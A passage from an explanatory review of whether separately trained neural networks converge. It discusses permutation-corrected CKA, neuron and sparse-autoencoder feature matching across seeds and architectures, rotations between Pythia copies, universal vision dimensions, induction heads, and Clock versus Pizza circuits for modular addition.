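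### The permutation correction and what survives it

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring chance directly, a step similar in purpose to the estimate of accidental matches in a gene search:

1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and use the same shuffle for all its layers.
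3. Repeat the whole calculation, including the search, and do this for several hundred different shuffles.
4. Find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed.
5. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

With a threshold of 0.40, a raw score of 0.45 becomes a corrected score of 0.08, while a perfect score stays at 1. In tests on unrelated random data, corrected scores stayed near zero however wide or deep the simulated networks were.

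They then repeated the Wikipedia comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between linear CKA and the language networks' ability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the networks agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how close they were.

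Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods rather than on a shared overall arrangement. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is a weaker claim, since two networks with the same arrangement must have the same neighbours, but two with the same neighbours can be arranged differently. However, a correlation of 0.45 still indicates some agreement, and the correction may have removed some real agreement.

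Shi and colleagues found a way this could happen. The threshold depends mainly on whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. In three sizes of the language network LLaMA-1, the threshold rose faster than the score, and the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared layers at a fixed depth, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families of language networks they tested. So it is still unclear whether the overall arrangements are converging.

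The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for one family of networks, at a fixed depth, the trends in both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap reversed. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim based on a trend across a few network sizes.

### Relationships without distances

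*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that the contrast between local and overall agreement was misleading. Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale, because the former depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA also depends on distances.

To separate these differences, You and colleagues added an overall measure that ignores distances. They linked all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects everything with the smallest total distance, and counted the links that two networks' trees share. They also made stricter versions of both measures, in which a shared link counts for less if the networks disagree about its length:

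weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / t)

Lengths are measured relative to each network's typical large distance. A smaller t makes the comparison stricter. With t = 0.1, a 10 percent disagreement reduces a link's weight to 0.39.

After the permutation correction, all 204 pairs of networks shared significantly more tree links than expected by chance, and overlap generally rose with network size, as it did for neighbours. When lengths had to match, agreement fell at almost the same rate for both measures. At t = 0.1, neighbours kept 39 percent of their original score and trees kept 35 percent. At t = 0.01, both kept less than 6 percent. The upward trend with size also flattened, which is more informative than the drop in scores because a stricter test is bound to lower them.

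A study by You and colleagues concluded that networks converge much more on the relationships between inputs, both local and overall, than on the distances between them. The evidence on distances is fairly convincing, but the evidence for overall agreement is weaker than it looks. It relies on links shared by the networks' minimum spanning trees, and such a tree always includes the local link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these local links made up about 88 percent of the shared links. The remaining links usually matched more often than chance, but no trend with network size has been established.

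Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, still compared the 10 nearest neighbours but searched for them among 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024. The overlap between a vision network and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both networks may match a photograph of a car with the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision network can find a car in the same pose while the language network finds a caption about the same make.

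Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection makes the same measure stricter, because the ten nearest inputs are then much closer. When the number of nearest inputs compared grows along with the collection, the overlap stays roughly constant. Fine agreement can also persist under the stricter measure. In the larger collections, pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap between copies of the language network Pythia-410M that differed only in seed barely changed as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 inputs. These results are more encouraging than the comparison between images and text for anyone hoping to reuse a finding in a similar network.

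### Similar arrangements, different mechanisms

A high similarity score doesn't show that two networks compute the same thing. In the two-neuron example, a second network could have the same activations, 3 and 1, but weights of −1 and 2 in the next layer. Its output would be −1 instead of 5, yet the first layers would score perfectly on both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. Conversely, in the example with the stretching matrix V, two networks have the same output but a CKA below 1.

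Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out this separation mathematically for two-layer linear networks and found it in simulations of nonlinear ones. They also found that networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom in how they represent their inputs, and must use representations suited to the task. If training favours such robust networks, similar activations may reflect shared robustness as well as a shared task.

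Two networks can also produce the same arrangement in different ways. None of these measures would reliably distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector as long as fur and dogs appear together in the test photographs. Stitching comes closest to testing a mechanism because it runs the later layers, but *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that stitching can miss differences in which inputs produce a given set of activations. According to *Representation biases* (2025), many neuroscientists also require a causal effect, as Barez and colleagues do for features.

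A low score is hard to interpret too. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), CKA grouped networks by architecture even when they had learned the same task. That could mean the architectures solved the task differently, or only that they represented the same solution differently.

Williams compares the proper use of these scores with how biologists used a correlation in kidneys. In the 1960s, they noticed that species with a thicker inner kidney region could produce more concentrated urine. The correlation was valuable because it helped them confirm and refine an account of how the kidney concentrates urine. Similarly, a researcher can use a high score between two layers to decide where to look for a known feature in a new network, but not to conclude that the feature is there.

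## Which individual features recur in separately trained networks

Researchers have matched the parts of networks one by one to find out whether a particular feature in one network has a counterpart in another. They started with neurons, because a network's architecture already defines them.

### Matching single neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image networks that differed only in random seed. All four had nearly the same architecture as AlexNet and named the right object in about 59 percent of new photographs. The researchers matched neurons in the same layer of different networks by how strongly their activations on these photographs correlated.

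In the first layer, some neurons had a counterpart with a correlation close to 1, while for others the best match was only about 0.3. Later layers also had both close matches and neurons with no counterpart. On average, the matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

The matches got worse when Li and colleagues allowed each neuron only one partner. They suggested a possible reason: one network might use six neurons to represent human faces and another only five. Both groups could represent the same variety of faces, but the sixth neuron would end up with an almost unrelated partner. Their other tests fit this explanation, since groups of neurons in different networks often covered the same small region of activation space even when the individual neurons pointed in different directions.

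Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar test on language networks. They compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language network from OpenAI, that differed only in seed. The test text contained 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To correct for chance matches, the researchers subtracted the best correlation a neuron could reach after they randomly rotated the other network's activations:

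excess correlation = best match − best match after random rotation

They averaged this over the other four copies and called a neuron universal if the average exceeded 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is obviously right. In the medium-sized GPT-2, just over 1 percent of neurons (1,253 of 98,304) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, another language network, and about 4 percent in the small GPT-2.

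Most of these universal neurons were easy to describe. The most common kind responded to a specific word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons responded to plurals, to negation, to a topic such as medicine, or to any token that follows one containing a comma.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the network's output. Some neurons make a group of related tokens more likely, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others make such a group less likely. In all five copies, neurons that promote tokens became more common from about the middle layer onwards, and neurons that suppress tokens predominated near the end. Few individual neurons recurred across the copies, but this arrangement did, and it was largely the same in five Pythia networks of different sizes.

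The few neurons that recur seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 during training and found that switching off these "universal" neurons made the networks' predictions significantly worse. The neurons appeared early in training, and more than 80 percent of them were still universal at the next stage checked.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low overall share as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. Two 2026 papers challenge that view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that InceptionV1's confusing neurons, such as the one for cats and cars, resulted mostly from weak research tools and flaws in its architecture. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated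 concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of cases.

These results concern how readable neurons are within a network, not whether they recur across networks. Two networks could both have perfectly readable neurons and still divide faces among those neurons differently. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap do compare neurons across networks, but only between fine-tuned copies and their originals, whose neurons match because the copies start from the originals' weights.

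However, Shone and Dunlap's approach suggests a better way to match neurons, which is by what they add to the output. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons by when they are active, which would miss two neurons that do the same job in somewhat different circumstances. The true share of recurring neurons could therefore be higher than 1 to 4 percent.

### Features in place of neurons

Since about 2023, most comparisons have used sparse autoencoders instead. An autoencoder takes a layer's activations h and rebuilds them from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

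- fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)
- h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The encoder direction eᵢ and the constant bᵢ determine how strongly feature i is active, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature adds to the reconstructed activations. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the features' total activity. The penalty pushes most features to zero. TopK, a newer design, keeps only the k most active features instead of using a penalty.

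Researchers can train an autoencoder on almost any network, so they can compare two networks even when their neurons aren't comparable. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders to compare a transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M. Mamba's architecture carries information forward through a text in a running summary and has no close equivalent of a transformer's neurons. Both networks were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and split text into the same tokens.

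The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They ran a million tokens through both networks and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature in any layer with the highest correlation. Then they repeated the search with several other partners:

| What Wang and colleagues compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia features with a randomised autoencoder | Below 0.2 |
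| Pythia neurons with the nearest equivalent in Mamba | 0.291 |
| Pythia features with Mamba features | 0.681 |
| Pythia features with those of a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Features of two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The counterparts tended to be at the same relative depth. A feature for the phrase "more or less", for example, was in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba.

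The last row of the table involves only one network, so a perfect tool would have scored 1, but the average was 0.806. The Mamba comparison fell short of 1 by 0.319. About 60 percent of that shortfall (0.194) appeared when only the autoencoder's seed changed. Training Pythia from another seed accounts for roughly another 25 percent, and the change of architecture for the remaining 14 percent or so. This split is only approximate, because averages of best matches don't strictly add up. The search in Mamba also had about twice as many layers to choose from, which probably raised its score slightly. Even so, the change of architecture seems to have lowered the score less than the autoencoder's inconsistency did.

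### When autoencoders disagree about the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an autoencoder's features depend on its random seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They then matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

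On one layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features in each autoencoder, 42 percent of the features were shared. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30 percent were. Training more autoencoders slowly increased the share of features that had a match. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

At least one of the unmatched features was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automatic test. So a researcher who finds a feature in one network but not in another can't conclude that the second network lacks it, because a second autoencoder trained on the first network might have missed it too.

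Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders when they had fewer features, trained for longer, or used the older penalty on activity instead of TopK. Earlier studies of small autoencoders with the older design had reported over 90 percent agreement on GPT-2. Wang and colleagues also used the older design in their main experiment, and they compared when features are active rather than which directions they point in, so their average of 0.806 doesn't contradict the 42 percent.

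In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on a single layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them, but most features recurred in either nearly every autoencoder or almost none.

As a group, the features that rarely reappeared still covered much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same land using different axes, one measuring distance north and east and the other north-east and north-west. This resembles Li and colleagues' example, in which a set of six neurons and a set of five represent the same faces.

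The unstable features also mattered less. The researchers deleted random groups of stable and unstable features, making the unstable groups four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. If that holds for other networks, the tool is inconsistent mostly on the less important features, and counting matched features makes two networks look more different than they are.

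Autoencoders can also produce false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every autoencoder in its public collection, Gemma Scope, from the same seed. They think this probably explains another team's success in matching features across neighbouring layers. A shared seed can give features similar starting directions, and the features can keep part of that similarity whatever they learn. A convincing description does not rule out an artefact, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also yield features with plausible descriptions, as Gerasimov and colleagues note.

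### A rotation between nine copies of Pythia

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found matched directions to be a poor guide. McCann trained autoencoders on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language network, that differed only in seed. In the intermediate layers, at least 99 percent of the features in one copy had a match in another with a cosine similarity above 0.5 between decoder directions, and the average similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. By this common measure, the copies had learned nearly the same features.

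McCann then applied the first copy's autoencoder to the other copies' activations and measured how well it rebuilt them:

explained variance = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average)

Both errors are sums of squares. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a negative score means guessing the average would have been more accurate. The scores were negative from the third layer onwards.

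We would expect this failure if the copies' activations were rotated relative to one another, which a transformer allows. In the earlier example, a 90-degree rotation turned the activations (3, 1) into (−1, 3). A feature with encoder direction (2, −1) gets an input of 5 from the original activations but −5 from the rotated ones, so it would be inactive when it should be active.

To correct for this, McCann ran the same text through two copies and found the rotation R that brought their activations closest together, the one that minimises

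‖A₂ · R − A₁‖

where A₁ and A₂ are the two tables of activations. After this rotation, the first copy's autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the other copies. The rotations themselves were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the copies had no preferred axes in common.

That makes the earlier match between decoder directions puzzling, because a random rotation should have destroyed it. Pythia-70m has 512 activations at each point, and the autoencoders had eight times as many features, or 4,096. The best of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.16 with any given direction, far below 0.91. McCann doesn't say whether the autoencoders started from the same seed, as Gemma Scope's did. A shared seed could explain the match, because it would produce one whatever the networks had learned.

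The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence than it looks. McCann ran the same experiment on a tiny network that tracks nested brackets, and used random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations as a control. The autoencoder explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in the noise, almost as much as in the rotated activations. So a good reconstruction may require only that the averages and correlations match.

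A stricter test is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51 percent of features then exceeded 0.5, so many features still don't carry over individually. For a network of this size, these results support the claim that a rotation accounts for much of the difference between seeds, which is weaker than McCann's conclusion that sets of features are universal up to a rotation. The rotation is still worth fitting before moving an autoencoder from one copy to another. McCann didn't test networks with more than 10 billion weights.

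*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) provides some independent support for the rotation. It describes language networks that each learned a single language, so they shared no training text. After a single rotation, the nearest activation in the other network was the correct counterpart 98.1 percent of the time for English and French, and 98.7 percent for English and Russian, at the best layers. More flexible maps did no better. But finding the correct counterpart among a set of candidates doesn't show that individual features match.

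### Object categories in 162 vision networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided the rotation problem by describing every feature in terms of photographs. They gave 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object to 162 vision networks and recorded the second-to-last layer. For each network, they made a table S of how similar it found every pair of photographs, then looked for a much smaller table W, with no negative numbers, such that

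S ≈ W · Wᵀ

The matrix W has one row per photograph and 50 columns, which the researchers call dimensions. One dimension might have high values for photographs of animals, and another for red things. The researchers gave all the networks the same photographs, so they could compare dimensions directly. They scored each dimension by how closely it matched its counterparts in the other 161 networks. A score of 0 means the match was no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match in every network.

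The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of this method on the same network also differed, typically agreeing at only 0.84, so the best dimensions reached about 64 percent of the highest possible score. Networks with random weights scored close to 0. The ranking of the networks stayed much the same when the researchers switched to photographs of objects in cluttered rooms and at odd angles.

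People who looked at the top photographs for each dimension found no clear pattern in 4 percent of the most universal dimensions and 78 percent of the least universal. About 80 percent of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by their subject, sometimes combined with their appearance. The more network-specific dimensions mostly reflected differences within a category, such as colour or viewpoint.

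Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. The evidence is good that a network's size and its accuracy on a standard test don't explain it, since both had almost no correlation with universality. The evidence that the training objective doesn't explain it is weaker. One comparison of three objectives included only nine networks, and the large difference it found was not statistically significant. In another comparison, of 23 networks with the same architecture and data, the task made a large difference. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from images. A network trained only on faces scored about half as high as similar networks trained on varied objects. These results fit the idea that networks converge because of common pressures, since most of the 162 networks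 had learned from broad collections of everyday photographs.

Brains face some of the same pressures as neural networks. Mahner and colleagues used recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. The more universal a network's dimensions, the better it predicted the monkeys' neural activity, with a correlation of 0.74. More universal dimensions also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, but the advantage was small. The universal half of a network's dimensions predicted 42 percent of these choices and the other half 37 percent, where guessing would get 33 percent.

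Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, had found a similar link with scans of human brains. They scored more than 200,000 dimensions by how well other networks could predict each one. Most were specific to one network. But keeping only a network's most universal dimensions, fewer than ten of them, had little effect on its overall similarity to the brain. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, only because they processed the same images, but these resembled the brain much less. Trained networks had universal dimensions at every depth, which extends the 2020 evidence from *Zoom In* well beyond the early layers.

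These studies don't settle whether animals have high-low frequency detectors, as *Zoom In* suggested they might. Each point in a brain scan pools the activity of thousands of neurons, and the macaque recordings combined the activity of several. A dimension can predict such signals well even if no single neuron responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. To test for such neurons, researchers would need to record from single neurons while showing an animal suitable images.

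### The features most likely to recur

In language networks, the best candidates for recurring features are those for particular words, phrases and grammatical roles. Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic descriptions of stable features mentioned phrases 32 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. This seems to conflict with the result for neurons, where the most common universal type responded to a word or part of a word. But some stable features were also for single words, and the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Stability may depend as much on how often a pattern occurs in the text as on how simple it is.

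It is harder to say how well abstract features recur. Wang and colleagues noticed that a feature's complexity affects its correlation score, so a pair of features with a higher score is not always closer in meaning. An abstract feature may therefore score low because it is hard to measure, even if it does recur.

In vision networks, simple patterns recur most clearly near the input and everyday object categories near the output. However, the features that recur aren't always the ones a network relies on most. GPT-2 relied mostly on its stable features, but in the 162 vision networks, universal dimensions contributed no more than the others to which photographs a network represented as similar. A catalogue of universal dimensions would therefore leave out much of what each network represents.

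## Whether networks reach the same result by the same circuit

Two networks can share a feature but compute it or use it differently. Researchers have to compare the networks' circuits to find out whether they do, and Olah expected circuits to recur less reliably than features. A small circuit that continues repeated patterns in text has the best record of recurring across networks.

### Induction heads

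Transformers move information between tokens with components called attention heads. At each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, then copies in information from each in proportion to its weight. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied two heads that work together. Suppose a network has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next token:

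1. A head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's activations. At "sat", the record is "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer gives most of its weight to tokens whose record is "cat". Here that token is "sat".
3. The later head, called an induction head, copies "sat" forward and makes it more likely as the next token.

These steps work for any tokens, so the two heads can also continue a repeated string of random tokens. Olsson and colleagues used such strings to test for induction heads. A head counts as one if it attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes that token more likely to come next.

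"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed abruptly and early in networks of every size, except those with only one layer. One-layer networks can't contain the circuit because it needs heads in two layers. At the same point in training, the networks also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, the timing of this improvement changed too.

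In small networks, switching off the induction heads removed much of the improvement. In large networks, the evidence that induction heads cause most of it is only correlational, and other researchers have since questioned how much the heads contribute.

The test also measures a head's behaviour, not how its weights produce that behaviour. Olsson and colleagues had worked out the mechanism from the weights only in very small attention-only transformers. It is well established that large networks contain heads with the same behaviour, and plausible, but less certain, that those heads work the same way.

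Wang and colleagues found induction circuits with a similar structure in Mamba, a non-transformer model that has no attention heads. But Mamba writes information about a token into its running summary one position late. In the example, it would store "cat" when it reaches "sat".

### Five senses of "the same circuit"

Mamba's circuit matches the transformer's only in some respects, so "the same" needs defining. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five definitions. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare cells across animals, since very different circuits can produce the same rhythm, as in Prinz's lobster simulations.

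| Sense | Two circuits match if they | Evidence Trott cites for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the same job | Present in networks of many sizes |
| Position | Are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Timing | Form at the same point in training | Similar course of development |
| Relation | Connect to other parts in the same way | Always paired with a previous-token head |
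| Weight space | Occupy the same region of possible weights | None |

Trott regards function as the minimum, and the other four as extra information about how far a finding extends.

He tested timing and position on heads that attend to the previous token, as in the first step of the induction circuit. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia networks, with 14 million to 410 million weights, and ran ten English stories through each network at 16 points in training. Each head's score was its average weight on the previous token:

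R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the weight that token i gives to the token before it, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a four-token sentence scores 0.8.

In almost every network, the highest-scoring head followed the same course. Its score began to rise sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation in this score across all four sizes. The curves of two seeds correlated at 0.99 on average when the networks were the same size and 0.95 when they were not. In larger networks, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher level.

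The best head's position was less regular. In the smallest network, it was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Its position also varied across network sizes, with only a weak tendency towards the middle layers.

The correlations slightly exaggerate the regularity, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once will correlate strongly. The narrow window in which the rise began is better evidence of regularity. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his results don't show that the heads affect the networks' predictions in the same way.

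### Addition on a clock

Researchers have argued most about whether circuits match in networks trained on a much simpler task, modular addition. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The networks are small enough for researchers to work out almost everything they compute, so it should be easy to see whether two of them use the same method.

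Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a one-layer transformer solved the task with rotations. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 3 becomes 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, combines them with the standard formulas for the sum of two angles, and gives each possible answer c the score

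cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle per unit. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

One circle isn't enough when there are many numbers. With 59 numbers, each step is only about 6 degrees, so an answer that is off by one scores 0.99. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turns 17 times as fast, the same wrong answer scores −0.24. The wrong answer's total over the two circles is 0.76, compared with 2 for the right answer.

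Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether networks would use the same method for other operations. One of their tasks was to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. There are 120 such reorderings. They proposed that a network represents each one as a matrix, ρ, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and gives each possible answer c the score

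trace(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the three matrices cancel out, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda's method is a special case.

Every network Chughtai and colleagues examined appeared to use this method, across seven sets of operations and two architectures. But reorderings can be turned into matrices in several ways, and networks that differed only in seed chose different ones. Across 50 seeds, most networks used two of the six basic options, some used more, and none used the largest. Networks also learned the options in different orders. The researchers concluded that universality held only in a weak sense, because the principle recurs but the particular features and circuits are partly arbitrary.

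### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found what looked like a deeper difference. They named Nanda's method the Clock. It requires the network to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention weights so that the network could only add, it still learned the task perfectly, apparently by a different method they named the Pizza.

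A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, close to the centre. For 12 and 1, which also add up to 1, it is at 15 degrees again but near the rim. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. The score is

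|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza score has two factors. The first is the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint between the two numbers, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance is 0.97 for 12 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is zero for opposite numbers such as 12 and 6, so the method fails for them. Pizza networks get around this by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

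Zhong and colleagues had good evidence for the difference. When they kept only one circle of a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. As they gradually restored normal attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched only after more of it had been restored.

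Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have had imperfect circles, but some had arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are much the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are two ways to program one algorithm, and compares both to a classical theorem about remainders. By that theorem, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron in these networks is active for a group of answers close together on its circle, and only the right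 answer belongs to the active groups on every circle.

This description predicts that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so although it is abstract, it could be proved wrong. McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in all the architectures they tested.

McCracken and colleagues also try to settle a disagreement about the reorderings. Stander and colleagues had examined networks trained just as Chughtai's were, but reached a different conclusion about which algorithm the networks contain. In their account, which uses no matrices, neurons respond to cosets, which are groups of reorderings with something in common, such as which object ends up first. McCracken and colleagues see their own groups of nearby answers as a looser version of cosets.

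In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reported in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that two of Zhong's own networks, a Clock and a Pizza, both showed the Pizza's pattern. They had downloaded the networks and examined the numbers that reach the first layer of neurons after attention. In both, the points for all pairs of inputs formed the same flat disc, whereas a Clock should have produced a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

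They also proved that if each neuron responds to a and b with waves of the same frequency, and the two waves obey certain symmetry conditions, the only possible shapes at this stage are the disc and the torus (the surface of a doughnut). Flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc, so they regard both as versions of a single geometry. They conclude that the Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't occur in practice.

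They give strong evidence that Clock and Pizza networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues believed, but not that the networks are identical. Some neurons in the networks with normal attention contain a trace of the multiplication that defines the Clock. The networks also still differ on one of Zhong's original tests, which checks whether small changes to a and to b affect the output in the same way. On a measure of statistical distance where 0 means no difference, the two architectures were 0.78 apart on this test, but only 0.03 apart in where their neurons were most active.

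### One algorithm in 154 neurons or 254

Networks that agree on the algorithm can still implement it very differently. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into changes of weights. Every rule that led to good performance on new sums produced the same wave-based computation, and none produced a Pizza. They then estimated how many neurons in a layer of 256 did the work:

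effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. Four equal neurons count as 4, while four neurons with sizes 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 1.6.

A standard learning rule gave about 154 effective neurons. When the researchers changed the rule so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the number rose to 254, and accuracy on new sums fell by only about two percentage points.

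The difference matters when a network is damaged or has to learn a new task. When Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random, networks with widely spread circuits performed better than those with concentrated circuits. Networks with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast, mostly by recruiting neurons they had hardly used. These hidden differences resemble developmental system drift in worms, whose guts look alike until researchers remove a protein.

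Whether these networks use the same circuit therefore depends on how closely we look:

| Level of description | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes |
| General strategy of combining several periodic clues | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Formula that combines a and b | Disputed (Clock or Pizza) |
| Choice of matrices for reorderings | Varies with the seed |
| Number of neurons | Varies with the learning rule |

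A researcher can rely on the upper rows to know whether a network will handle new sums correctly, but would have to measure the last row again in each network to predict the effect of deleting 50 neurons.

### Different prompts, different circuits

The comparisons so far have assumed that each network has one circuit per task, but sometimes a single circuit serves several tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports Feucht and colleagues' finding that the language network Llama-3.1-8B uses the same compact circuit for ordinary sums, for "What month is six months after August?" and for similar questions about weekdays.

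Other tasks are less tidy. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in three language networks with a standard method. A program estimates how much each connection between components contributes to the right answer on a set of prompts, and keeps the most important ones, for example the top 5 percent. The researchers then disable everything else, by substituting activations from an altered prompt, and calculate

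faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (whole network − empty)

Each term measures how strongly the right answer is favoured over a wrong one, and "empty" means no connections are left intact. If the whole network scores 5, the empty one 1 and the circuit 4, faithfulness is 0.75.

Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each of four tasks. In one task, the network reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". A variant might involve three people or use the passive voice. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others.

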